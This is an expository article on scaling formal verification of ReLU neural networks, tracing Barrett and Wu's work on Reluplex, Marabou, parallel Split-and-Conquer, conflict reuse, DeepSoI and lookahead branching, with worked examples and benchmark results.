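# Scaling neural network verification: the work of Clark Barrett and Haoze Wu

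## What complete verification does and why large networks defeat it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish whether a trained network has a required property across a whole region of inputs, while testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof that the property holds or a concrete input that violates it. This guarantee can require running time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

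Clark Barrett is a computer scientist at Stanford and, according to Stanford Engineering's *Clark Barrett*, an early pioneer of neural network verification. He published the verifier Reluplex with Guy Katz and others in 2017. Haoze Wu finished a PhD under Barrett in 2024 and is now an assistant professor at Amherst College. Their joint work centres on Marabou, an open-source verifier from 2019. Marabou began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024).

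### Queries and their two answers

A verifier works on a query, which consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden kind of output. It checks whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. The answer SAT (for "satisfiable") means that one does, so the property fails, and the verifier returns that input as a counterexample. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

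The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that fit in three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

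In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. In the query for this property, the allowed inputs are the distances, angles and speeds that describe such an encounter, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Reluplex returned UNSAT for all 42 networks tested. Another property requires one network, given a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", to either repeat that advisory or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex returned SAT, with an input on which the network did neither. Simulations had already hinted at a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table, and the counterexample confirmed it.

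Image classifiers need a different kind of property, because nobody can specify exactly which pixel patterns make a 3. The usual choice is local robustness, which requires that changing each pixel of a correctly labelled image by at most δ never changes the label. The allowed inputs form a small box around the image, and an output is forbidden if another label scores at least as high as the correct one. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers (2017) tested a version of this property on a handwritten 3, checking whether a network of 1,341 nodes could classify a nearby image as a 4. When each pixel away from the border could change by up to 8 per cent, Ehlers's verifier, Planet, proved in under two minutes that this was impossible. At 12 per cent, Planet had not finished after four hours. Both runs used the same network and image, so network size alone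 does not determine how hard a query is.

The difficulty comes from the activation functions. In the networks discussed here, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each ReLU has an active phase, in which its output equals its input, and an inactive phase, in which its output is zero. If the phase of every ReLU were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a linear-programming solver could answer the query quickly. But over a wide box of inputs, many ReLUs can be in either phase.

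### A network with two neurons

A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how verifiers deal with this. The input x lies between −1 and 1. Both hidden neurons receive x unchanged, so h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x), and the output is y = h1 − h2. The query is whether y can reach 0.25. A person can see at once that it cannot, because h1 and h2 are always equal and y is therefore always 0. A verifier has to prove this with rules that also work on networks too large for anyone to read.

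The rule that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. Here h1 and h2 both stay between 0 and 1. Subtracting the smallest h2 from the largest h1 gives y ≤ 1, which is true but too loose to exclude 0.25. The two intervals don't capture that both neurons depend on the same x, so they allow h1 = 1 together with h2 = 0.

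A relaxation can restore part of that link. It replaces the query with a looser one that is easy to solve and that allows everything the real network can do, plus some things it cannot. Ehlers introduced the version now known as the Planet relaxation. Drawn on a graph, a ReLU is a bent line, flat to the left of zero and rising to the right. If its input z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, the Planet relaxation lets the pair (z, h) fall anywhere in the triangle between the bent line and the straight line joining its two ends:

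h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the example z is simply x, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper edge is h = 0.5x + 0.5. The verifier now maximizes h1 − h2 with both neurons inside the triangle at the same x. The maximum is at x = 0, where h1 can rise to 0.5 while h2 stays at 0, so y ≤ 0.5. If the query had asked about 0.6, the verifier could have stopped here with UNSAT. For 0.25 it cannot, because the relaxation still allows apparent solutions, even though the real network gives h1 = 0 at x = 0. The slanted edge makes this bound tighter than Reluplex's relaxation would, which used a flat ceiling, h ≤ u, and would again allow y = 1 in this example.

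So the verifier splits the query on the phase of h1. If h1 is active, then x ≥ 0 and h1 = x. Bound propagation over the smaller range from 0 to 1 shows that the input of h2 is never negative, so h2 is also active, which gives h2 = x and y = 0. If h1 is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and h1 = 0. The input of h2 is then never positive, so h2 = 0 and again y = 0. The two cases cover every allowed input and y never reaches 0.25 in either, so the answer is UNSAT. The verifier did not have to split on h2, because fixing the phase of h1 also fixed the phase of h2.

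This pattern is called branch and bound. The verifier splits a query into cases, bounds each case, discards those whose bounds rule out a counterexample, and splits the rest again. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed that Reluplex, Planet and several other verifiers are instances of it. They differ in how they compute bounds, what they split and which case they take next. For instance, a verifier can split the range of an input instead of fixing a ReLU. In the example, splitting x at 0 would have worked equally well. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs, but often inadequate on larger networks with many inputs.

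Most current verifiers still follow this scheme, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). Many keep the slanted upper edge of the triangle relaxation but replace the two lower edges with a single line whose slope the verifier can tune between 0 and 1, according to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026). The same paper argues that scalability depends critically on the branching heuristic, the rule that picks which undecided ReLU to split on next.

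### Why the cases multiply

Each undecided ReLU has two possible phases, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations. One ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations. In practice, bounds rule out most of these, often in large blocks, but they are not guaranteed to.

Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries on two ACAS Xu networks to general-purpose solvers, with a limit of four hours each. Four of these were SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Two of them solved none of the queries, and the other two solved two each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, each in about a second, and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the five that timed out were the ones where it could not avoid splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

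A cleverer algorithm might be expected to avoid the explosion altogether. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt it, because the problem is NP-complete: it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. The proof by Katz and colleagues translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a query. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". With true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

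1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

This equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. A network can add up the results for all n clauses, and the sum can reach n exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could quickly determine whether the sum can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired. One problem was that a network accepts any real number, and the part of the construction meant to keep its inputs close to 0 or 1 let other values through. Sälzer and Lange substituted a pair of ReLUs that compute

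max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also changed what counts as evidence for a SAT answer. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself, without showing that its digits stay reasonably few. Sälzer and Lange used the list of ReLU phases, which linear programming can check in polynomial time. It follows that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the ReLUs are where the hardness lies. Depth is no precondition for it, since the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer.

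A verifier can list the regions of input space on which the network is linear and check each in turn. A network with ℓ layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) such regions. For an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers and five inputs, the exponent is 30. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that no algorithm does essentially better than this brute-force listing in the worst case, provided the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is) holds.

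*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can be hard even when a network's weights do not line up exactly. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network after random noise is added to its parameters, even if the network has only one hidden layer and the noise level stays fixed as the network grows.

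All of this concerns worst cases, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. How well a verifier performs on a real network has to be tested experimentally.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex is based on the assumption that most ReLUs do not matter to a given query. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that starts from a trial assignment of values and corrects violations one at a time. Reluplex stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily lets them disagree. It first repairs the linear constraints. If a ReLU is then violated, it changes one of that ReLU's two values to match the other and returns to the linear constraints. It splits on a ReLU's phase only after it has had to repair that ReLU five times.

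On a SAT query this can avoid splitting entirely. Katz and colleagues give a two-neuron example in which the output equals the input for inputs between 0 and 1. They ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1, and a few repairs lead to the satisfying input 0.5 without a split.

The opposite happens with the network y = h1 − h2. Suppose all values start at 0. To make y = 0.25, Reluplex can raise h1 to 0.25, but ReLU(0) is 0, so the first ReLU is now violated. Raising x to 0.25 repairs it but violates the second, which should now output 0.25 as well. Raising h2 to 0.25 brings y back to 0, so h1 has to go up to 0.5, and the first ReLU is violated again. Repairs can continue like this indefinitely. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) observe in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* that only branching breaks such a cycle. Their own procedure, now Marabou's default,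 guides the search instead. In this network, a single split ends the cycle, for the reason already given.

Reluplex also tightens bounds as it goes, which greatly reduced the splitting needed on the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the new bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive. Even so, one property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow, took about 1.5 million splits and more than four and a half days of computing in total to prove on 41 networks, and four more networks timed out. That is a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible cases, but still a lot of computation for networks of 300 neurons. For speed, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, with checks that kept rounding errors small but did not rule out a wrong answer.

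In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) divided the cases among multiple processors. They estimated that general-purpose solvers could handle networks with roughly tens of neurons. Specialised verifiers, including Reluplex, Planet and Marabou, could handle hundreds to a few thousand, but many networks in real use had several orders of magnitude more.

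## Splitting a query across processors and reusing what each part learns

Once a verifier has split a query into parts, several processors can work on them at the same time because no part depends on the result of another. Dividing the work evenly is difficult, since some parts take seconds and others take hours, and nobody knows in advance which are which. If eight processors receive one part each, seven may soon be idle while the eighth is still working.

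### Split-and-Conquer

Wu and colleagues deal with this by giving each part a time limit and splitting any part that exceeds it into smaller parts. They call the algorithm Split-and-Conquer, after Cube-and-Conquer, a similar method for very hard problems in Boolean logic.

The algorithm first divides the query into as many parts as there are processors and places them in a queue, each with the same time budget. In the experiments, this was a tenth of a second per neuron, or about 30 seconds for an ACAS Xu network. Each free processor takes the next part from the queue and runs Marabou on it. If Marabou finds a counterexample, it is also a counterexample to the original query, so the whole run stops with SAT. If Marabou proves the part UNSAT, the processor discards it. If the budget runs out first, the processor splits the part into four smaller ones and adds them to the queue, each with a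 budget 1.5 times as large. Once the queue is empty and every processor has finished, the proofs together cover all allowed inputs, so the answer is UNSAT.

The budget grows so that stubborn parts eventually get enough time. After ten rounds of splitting, 30 seconds has become almost half an hour.

A call to Marabou that times out is wasted, because the four new parts start from scratch. Wu and colleagues proved that on an UNSAT query fewer than 1/N of the calls can end this way, where N is the number of parts made at each re-split. The proof is a matter of counting. If t calls time out, they add Nt parts to the queue, on top of the N₀ parts from the first split, and Marabou runs once on each part. The share of calls that time out is therefore

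t / (N₀ + Nt),

which is always below 1/N. With N = 4, it is below a quarter.

The theorem limits the number of wasted calls, but not the time they take. Suppose the first split makes four parts, each with a time limit of 30 seconds. Three of them take one second each. The fourth times out and is split into four more parts, which take two seconds each. One of the eight calls timed out, and it used 30 of the 41 seconds of computing.

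### What to split on

A good split makes both halves easier than the original query and about equally hard. As an example, Wu and colleagues compare a split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160. Both total 310 seconds, but two processors finish the first pair after 300 seconds and the second after 160. They also found that with many possible splits, one half or even both can take as long as the original query.

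The older version of the algorithm, from 2019, halved the range of an input. As Bunel and colleagues had found for input splitting in general, this works well with few inputs, such as the five in ACAS Xu, but badly with many, as in images. If a neuron adds up five inputs with equal weights and equal ranges, halving one range narrows the range of the sum by 10 per cent. If it adds up the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, halving one range narrows the sum's range by 0.06 per cent, which will rarely fix anything. Halving every range once would produce 32 parts for ACAS Xu and 2^784 for the digit.

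The alternative is to split on the phase of a ReLU. This always fixes at least that one ReLU, however many inputs the network has. The verifier then needs a quick way to choose among hundreds of undecided ReLUs, and Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called polarity for this purpose. If a ReLU's input can range from a to b, with a negative and b positive, its polarity is

(a + b) / (b − a).

For bounds of −2 and 2, the polarity is 0/4 = 0, and the two phases cover equal ranges. For bounds of −1 and 3, it is 2/4 = 0.5. The inactive phase then limits the ReLU's input to a range of length 1 and sets its output to 0, while the active phase allows any output from 0 to 3. Later layers get much tighter bounds in the inactive case, so that case will probably be much easier. To avoid such lopsided splits, Marabou picks the ReLU whose polarity is closest to zero. It considers only the first 5 per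 cent of undecided ReLUs, counting from the input side, because more of the network depends on the early ones. Polarity takes almost no computation, but it is only a proxy for how many other bounds the split would tighten, which is what matters.

Polarity also determines which phase Marabou tries first. It starts with the phase that has the wider range, which is more likely to contain a counterexample. With bounds of −1 and 3, that is the active phase. Marabou applies the same rule when it repairs a ReLU. If the input is −1 and the output is 1, changing either value can fix the mismatch, so Marabou changes the one that puts the ReLU in the phase with the wider range.

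Lopsided ReLUs make poor splits, but a verifier can often fix their phase quickly beforehand. Marabou does this in a preprocessing step called iterative propagation. For each undecided ReLU, it assumes the phase with the smaller range and tries to solve the query under that assumption for two seconds. If the result is UNSAT, that phase is impossible, and Marabou fixes the ReLU in the other phase. With bounds of −1 and 3, it would test the inactive phase and, if the result was UNSAT, treat the ReLU as active from then on. Each ReLU fixed this way tightens the bounds on others, so Marabou repeats the process until a pass makes no progress. The tests are independent, so they too can run in parallel. Longer tests fix more ReLUs, but in a separate trial on 120 queries, the extra time was no longer worthwhile beyond eight seconds per ReLU.

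### The test on 680 queries

Wu and colleagues tested these techniques on 180 ACAS Xu queries and 500 queries about image networks. Of the image queries, 300 concerned handwritten digits and 200 concerned networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. None of the networks was large, and the image networks had between 100 and 400 ReLUs. Each run was limited to one hour. The comparison included Neurify, a rival verifier that also runs in parallel.

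| Configuration | Cores | ACAS Xu (of 180) | Image networks (of 500) | Total (of 680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, sequential | 1 | 141 | 326 | 467 |
| Input splitting | 8 | 175 | 241 | 416 |
| ReLU splitting | 8 | 170 | 384 | 554 |
| All new techniques | 8 | 176 | 398 | 574 |
| Neurify | 8 | 172 | 361 | 533 |

The configuration with all the new techniques splits on inputs for ACAS Xu and on ReLUs for the image networks. It also uses iterative propagation and the polarity rule for trying phases.

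On the image networks, input splitting with eight cores solved 85 fewer queries than plain Marabou with one. Halving the range of a single pixel leaves a part almost as hard as the whole query. Whenever a processor's budget ran out, it started again on a part that was barely smaller, while plain Marabou could spend its whole hour on one search.

The rise from 467 to 574 is harder to interpret because the sequential version had one core and 8 GB of memory, while the others had eight cores and 64 GB. Each parallel run could use eight core-hours per query, compared with one for the sequential version, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of better splitting from that of more hardware. Running the sequential version for eight hours would have helped separate them, but Wu and colleagues did not report such a test. The rise from 416 to 574 is a fairer measure because both configurations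 had the same hardware. Of those 158 additional queries, 143 came from switching to ReLU splitting on the image networks, and 15 came from iterative propagation and the rule for trying phases.

Neurify solved fewer queries than Marabou but was much faster on many of them. It proved 133 ACAS Xu queries UNSAT in a total of 24 minutes, while Marabou with all the new techniques took about 15 hours to prove 131. Neurify splits the input region early and often, which settles easy queries quickly but makes the number of parts grow very rapidly on hard ones, and it solved very few queries after the first 25 minutes. Marabou splits later and kept solving queries for longer. Choosing the faster tool for each query would have solved significantly more queries than Marabou alone.

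### A thousand workers

To see how far the algorithm scales, Wu and colleagues also ran it on Amazon's cloud service with between 4 and 1,000 workers. They chose five of the hardest UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu that four cores could solve in under two hours, and split them by input range. The running time fell steadily up to over a hundred workers and then levelled off. By that point the runs took only a few minutes, so there may have been too little work left to share. The test therefore does not show how many workers harder queries could use before the running time levels off. It also did not measure how well ReLU splitting scales on image networks, which the paper lists as future work.

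Even perfect scaling would not overcome the exponential growth in the number of cases. If each additional binary split doubles the work, ten more splits multiply it by 2^10 = 1,024. A thousand workers can therefore handle only about ten more splits than one worker could in the same time, and a million workers about twenty. The work usually grows more slowly than this, but extra processors can at most divide it by a constant.

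That constant can still determine whether a particular query is feasible. In *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization* (2024), Huang, Yang and colleagues, including Wu and Barrett, used hundreds of processors to check whether networks converted to integer arithmetic remain equivalent to the originals. This is harder than verifying a single network because each query contains two. The team verified many cases that had been considered infeasible.

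### Passing conflicts to narrower queries

The other way to save time is to do less work in total. When a part timed out, the 2020 algorithm discarded everything the verifier had established about it. Marabou might have ruled out thousands of combinations of phases in those 30 seconds, and would then rule out many of them again while solving the four parts that replaced it. Wu and colleagues named the analysis of these ruled-out combinations as future work.

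*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a March 2026 paper by Raya Elsaleh, Liam Davis, Wu and Katz (without Barrett), extends Marabou to reuse what it learns from one query in later ones. Whenever this version of Marabou proves a branch of the search impossible, it records the combination of phases fixed on that branch, which is called a conflict. A later query on the same network can reuse the conflict if its allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are all among those of the earlier query.

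A small example shows why this condition matters. Two inputs, x1 and x2, may each move by at most r from zero, and the network contains the neurons

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.06) and ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.06).

For both neurons to be active, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 must each be at least 0.06. Adding the two conditions gives x1 ≥ 0.06, which radius r = 0.05 rules out. Either neuron can be active alone at this radius, but "both active" is a conflict. Bound propagation would miss it because it bounds each neuron separately.

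The conflict still holds at radius 0.03, because every input allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, where the verifier has already shown that no input makes both neurons active. It no longer holds at radius 0.08, because one of the newly allowed inputs, x1 = 0.07 with x2 = 0, makes both neurons active. A verifier that reused the conflict at 0.08 would skip part of the search where a counterexample might lie, and could wrongly answer UNSAT.

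By the same reasoning, a part of a split query can reuse conflicts from the part it came from. The two halves of a split cannot share conflicts under this rule because neither contains the other.

Marabou gives the inherited conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that works with true-or-false statements and handles very large collections of them quickly. At each step of the search, Marabou also gives the solver the phases fixed so far. If these include every phase in a conflict, Marabou abandons the branch at once. If they include all but one, the remaining ReLU must be in the phase opposite to the one in the conflict. In the example, once the first neuron is active, the second must be inactive.

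Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each of which produces a series of related queries. The first was to find the largest radius around an image within which a digit classifier keeps its answer. The verifier tries a radius, then a smaller one if it finds a counterexample or a larger one if it proves the property. Since the radii go up as well as down, each query reuses only what the verifier learned from earlier queries with larger radii. With the new method, the average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 of the 1,000 images.

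The gain was largest on the second task, which resembles Split-and-Conquer most closely. The queries came from training a network to certify that a controller docks a spacecraft safely. Each query started with a time limit of five seconds. If it timed out, it was split at the middle of its widest input range, and the time limit was made 1.5 times larger. On the 491 queries that needed splitting, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. The method solved all of them, while the version without inheritance timed out on two. It did this with surprisingly few conflicts, an average of 7.9 per attempt, but a conflict that applies early can eliminate a large part of the search.

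Reuse made almost no difference to the final result of the third task. The verifier looked for a small set of pixels in a traffic-sign image that is enough to guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other pixels take. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. On those, reuse reduced the average size of the set by half a per cent, from 848.52 to 844.21 pixels. Recording conflicts sometimes put the version with reuse slightly behind for about the first 20 seconds, but after that it found smaller sets sooner.

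These conflicts are longer than necessary because Marabou records every phase fixed on a branch, including those irrelevant to the contradiction. *Picid*, by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues including Wu, Barrett and Katz (2025), presents a verifier built on Marabou that derives shorter conflicts from proofs. When Picid finds a branch impossible, it produces a weighted sum of linear constraints that would make zero a negative number. The conflict can omit phases whose constraints have no weight in the sum, unless the proof relies on them indirectly. If a branch fixed 20 phases and the proof needs only three, the shorter conflict rules out 2^17, or about 131,000, times as many combinations. On 214 UNSAT queries about robot navigation, a basic version of Marabou averaged 8.3 seconds without conflicts, 3.2 with full-length ones and 2.3 with those derived from proofs. Picid can also run Split-and-Conquer,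 but its processors do not yet share the conflicts they find.

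## Guiding the search with the sum of infeasibilities

Extra processors and recorded conflicts speed up case splitting. A verifier can also reduce the number of cases by searching each one more thoroughly before splitting it. Wu and colleagues did this in 2022 with DeepSoI, which replaced Reluplex's repair procedure in Marabou. Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time and has no measure of overall progress, which is why it can cycle through the same repairs on the two-neuron network. DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero.

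Barrett had already used this remedy on a different problem. The simplex method in most SMT solvers fixed one violated linear constraint at a time and could keep returning to the same state forever. In *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (2013), King, Barrett and Dutertre minimized the sum of all the violations instead. As long as that sum keeps falling, the solver cannot return to an earlier state, because every earlier state had a larger sum.

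### An error for each ReLU

Suppose that in the solver's current trial solution a ReLU has input b and output a. Wu and colleagues define its error as

min(a − b, a).

The Planet relaxation ensures that neither a nor a − b is negative. The error is therefore zero only if a = b, as in the active phase, or a = 0, as in the inactive phase. With b = 0.2 and a = 0.5, the output is 0.3 too high for the active phase and 0.5 too high for the inactive one, so the error is the smaller of the two, 0.3. The sum of infeasibilities adds up these errors over all the ReLUs. If a solution of the relaxation has a sum of zero, it satisfies every ReLU constraint exactly and is a real counterexample.

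A linear-programming solver cannot minimize this sum directly, because each "min" makes it nonlinear. Choosing one of the two terms for each ReLU in advance makes the sum linear. This choice only steers the solver towards solutions that fit one phase of each ReLU, whereas splitting on a phase forbids the other phase.

In the two-neuron network, the query asks whether y = h1 − h2 can reach 0.25. Both ReLUs have the input x, so there are four possible sums:

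h1 + h2, (h1 − x) + h2, h1 + (h2 − x), (h1 − x) + (h2 − x).

The solver minimizes each of the four sums within the relaxation, subject to h1 − h2 ≥ 0.25. The minimum is 0.25 for each, for example at x = 0, h1 = 0.25 and h2 = 0. A real counterexample would make at least one of the sums zero, so no counterexample exists and the answer is UNSAT.

### A random walk over the choices

With n ReLUs there are 2^n ways to choose the terms, as many as there are combinations of phases. DeepSoI explores them by a random walk and stops as soon as it reaches a sum whose minimum is zero. The walk starts from the phases that best fit a first solution of the relaxation. At each step, DeepSoI picks a ReLU at random, switches its term and has the solver minimize the new sum. This minimum is the cost of the new choice. If the cost has not risen, DeepSoI keeps the switch. If it has risen by Δ, DeepSoI keeps the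 switch with probability

exp(−βΔ).

Wu and colleagues set β to 10, so the search accepts a switch that raises the cost by 0.1 with probability exp(−1), or about 0.37, and one that raises it by 0.5 with probability less than 0.01. This acceptance rule is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard method in statistics. Accepting occasional increases lets the search move on when every single switch would raise the cost.

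The walk succeeds if the query on the same network is instead whether h1 + h2 can reach 1, which happens whenever x is at least 0.5. If the walk starts with the inactive term for both ReLUs, the sum is h1 + h2 and its minimum is 1. Switching the term for h1 lowers the minimum to 0.5, and switching the term for h2 as well lowers it to 0, at x = h1 = h2 = 0.5. This point is a real counterexample, which DeepSoI has found without splitting. The successive problems differ only in the sum to minimize, so the solver can continue from its last solution each time.

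### Inside branch and bound

The walk is much worse at proving UNSAT. A cost above zero rules out only one combination of phases, and even a network with 512 ReLUs can have about 10^154 combinations. Wu and colleagues showed that the probability of finding an existing counterexample approaches 1 as the walk continues, but they give no bound on how long this takes, so a long walk without success doesn't prove that there is no counterexample.

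For this reason, Marabou runs DeepSoI inside branch and bound, on each case the relaxation does not rule out. If the cost reaches zero, Marabou stops and returns SAT. In the main experiments, DeepSoI stopped searching a case after rejecting two switches, and Marabou then split the case.

The failed walk still helps Marabou choose the split. Each switch shows how strongly one ReLU affects the cost, and Marabou keeps a running average of these effects, called the ReLU's pseudo-impact. It starts at zero, and after a switch that changes the cost by Δ, up or down, the new value is

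½ × old value + ½ × Δ.

If switching a ReLU changes the cost by 0.4 and later by 0.1, its pseudo-impact goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.15. Marabou splits on the ReLU with the highest pseudo-impact. Fixing this ReLU is meant to either bring the cost close to zero, where a counterexample may be near, or push it up, which brings the case closer to a proof. Polarity depends only on a ReLU's own bounds, while pseudo-impact also reflects how the ReLU affects the query. Marabou uses an older rule for the first few levels of the search, where there have been too few switches for a reliable estimate.

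*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* proposes a related rule for the rival verifier α,β-CROWN. When the relaxation allows a false counterexample, the rule measures the gap between each ReLU's relaxed output and its true output at that point, and weights the gap by the ReLU's influence on the result. In one example, neuron A's input ranges from −2 to 18 and neuron B's from −4 to 4, so a rule based on width would split on A. But at the false counterexample A's gap is 1 and B's is 2, so B is the better split if both have equal influence. These gaps equal the errors DeepSoI would compute at the same point, but DeepSoI then tests the effect of switching a term.

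### Results on 990 queries

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs, using 90 queries for each. The networks classified handwritten digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs, or estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Each run was limited to one processor thread and one hour. The comparison included ERAN, a leading verifier at the time, and mixed-integer programming. The latter represents each undecided phase as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and leaves the whole query to the optimizer Gurobi. The table gives the number of queries solved in total and on three of the networks.

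| Method | All networks (of 990) | Digits, 512 ReLUs (of 90) | Taxiway, 2,048 ReLUs (of 90) | Photographs, 5,196 ReLUs (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound without DeepSoI | 463 | 47 | 2 | 21 |
| The same with DeepSoI | 711 | 66 | 70 | 51 |
| DeepSoI with pseudo-impact | 730 | 70 | 71 | 51 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 673 | 77 | 40 | 30 |
| ERAN | 663 | 76 | 40 | 31 |

The rise from 463 to 711 solved queries is the clearest evidence for DeepSoI, because both versions began with the same bounds and used Split-and-Conquer's branching rule. Pseudo-impact added only 19 queries. The details of the random walk also mattered little. A greedier version, which moved to a neighbour with a lower sum when it could and jumped at random only when stuck, solved 721. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the sum of infeasibilities.

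Mixed-integer programming solved more queries than the best version of DeepSoI on four networks: seven more on the smallest digit network, three more on the smallest photograph network and one more on each of two taxiway networks. ERAN solved more queries than DeepSoI overall when the time limit was under about 30 seconds, probably because the time DeepSoI spends on each case is not worthwhile for easy queries. Marabou later added a mode that passes the whole query to Gurobi, since the two approaches do well on different queries. Another new mode runs the same query on several processors with different random seeds, so that a lucky search on any one of them is enough. Wu and colleagues describe both modes in the 2024 paper on Marabou 2.0.

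The test left out α,β-CROWN and other verifiers that run on graphics processors (GPUs), because DeepSoI ran on ordinary processors. Wu and colleagues said they were not claiming that it outperformed all the leading tools. The result shows that DeepSoI improved Marabou and was competitive on the same kind of hardware.

DeepSoI outperformed ERAN mainly on SAT queries, as expected from a search for counterexamples, but longer walks sometimes helped with UNSAT queries too. In a separate trial on 360 queries, Wu and colleagues varied the number of rejected switches after which DeepSoI gives up. On 95 UNSAT queries that every setting solved, raising this number from one to three cut the average number of cases from 12,948 to 6,122 and the average time from 98 to 84 seconds, probably because the solver derives new bounds during the walk and can reuse them. At six rejections, the average time rose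 to 188 seconds because the walks took too long.

### Smaller perturbations than AutoAttack found

If DeepSoI mostly helps to find counterexamples, a faster tool might do the same job. Adversarial attacks are algorithms that look for an input on which a network fails but cannot prove that none exists. Wu and colleagues therefore compared DeepSoI with AutoAttack, a leading attack that combines several methods.

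The experiment used the first 40 correctly classified images for each of three digit-classification networks, or 120 cases. AutoAttack first looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network misclassify the image. DeepSoI then looked for a counterexample within a limit 2 per cent smaller, and kept lowering the limit until it proved that no counterexample remained or 30 minutes ran out. It found a smaller change than AutoAttack had in 53.3 per cent of cases. The average reduction was 26.3 per cent and the largest was 58 per cent.

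So a strong attack can considerably overestimate a network's robustness, even on small digit classifiers. The two methods were not tested on equal terms, though, because DeepSoI started from AutoAttack's result, aimed for the same wrong label and could run for up to half an hour. Wu and colleagues left the use of DeepSoI as a standalone attack to future work.

### Trying splits before choosing one

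Pseudo-impact estimates the effect of a split from what happened during the walk. A verifier can also try a split, see how much it helps and then undo it. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Davis, Zhou and colleagues, including Katz, Barrett and Wu, added this method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN. SAT solvers have long used it.

In Marabou, a quick rule based on polarity first picks ten candidate ReLUs. For each candidate, Marabou tries both phases and propagates the bounds. It then splits each of the two cases once more, on a ReLU that the ordinary branching rule selects, and counts how many other ReLUs now have a fixed phase. If one side of a split fixes p ReLUs and the other fixes q, the split scores

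pq / (p + q + 1).

A split that fixes nine ReLUs on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five on each side scores about 2.3. So the formula favours the even splits that polarity is meant to predict. With two levels of splits, Marabou applies the formula to the lower level first and then combines the resulting scores the same way.

With ten candidates and four final cases each, lookahead has to examine 40 cases before making a single real split. Marabou therefore uses it only on the top five levels of the search, where a poor choice affects everything below, and then returns to its ordinary rule. The existing rule in α,β-CROWN, filtered smart branching, is also a form of lookahead, but it tries one level of splits and does so at every decision.

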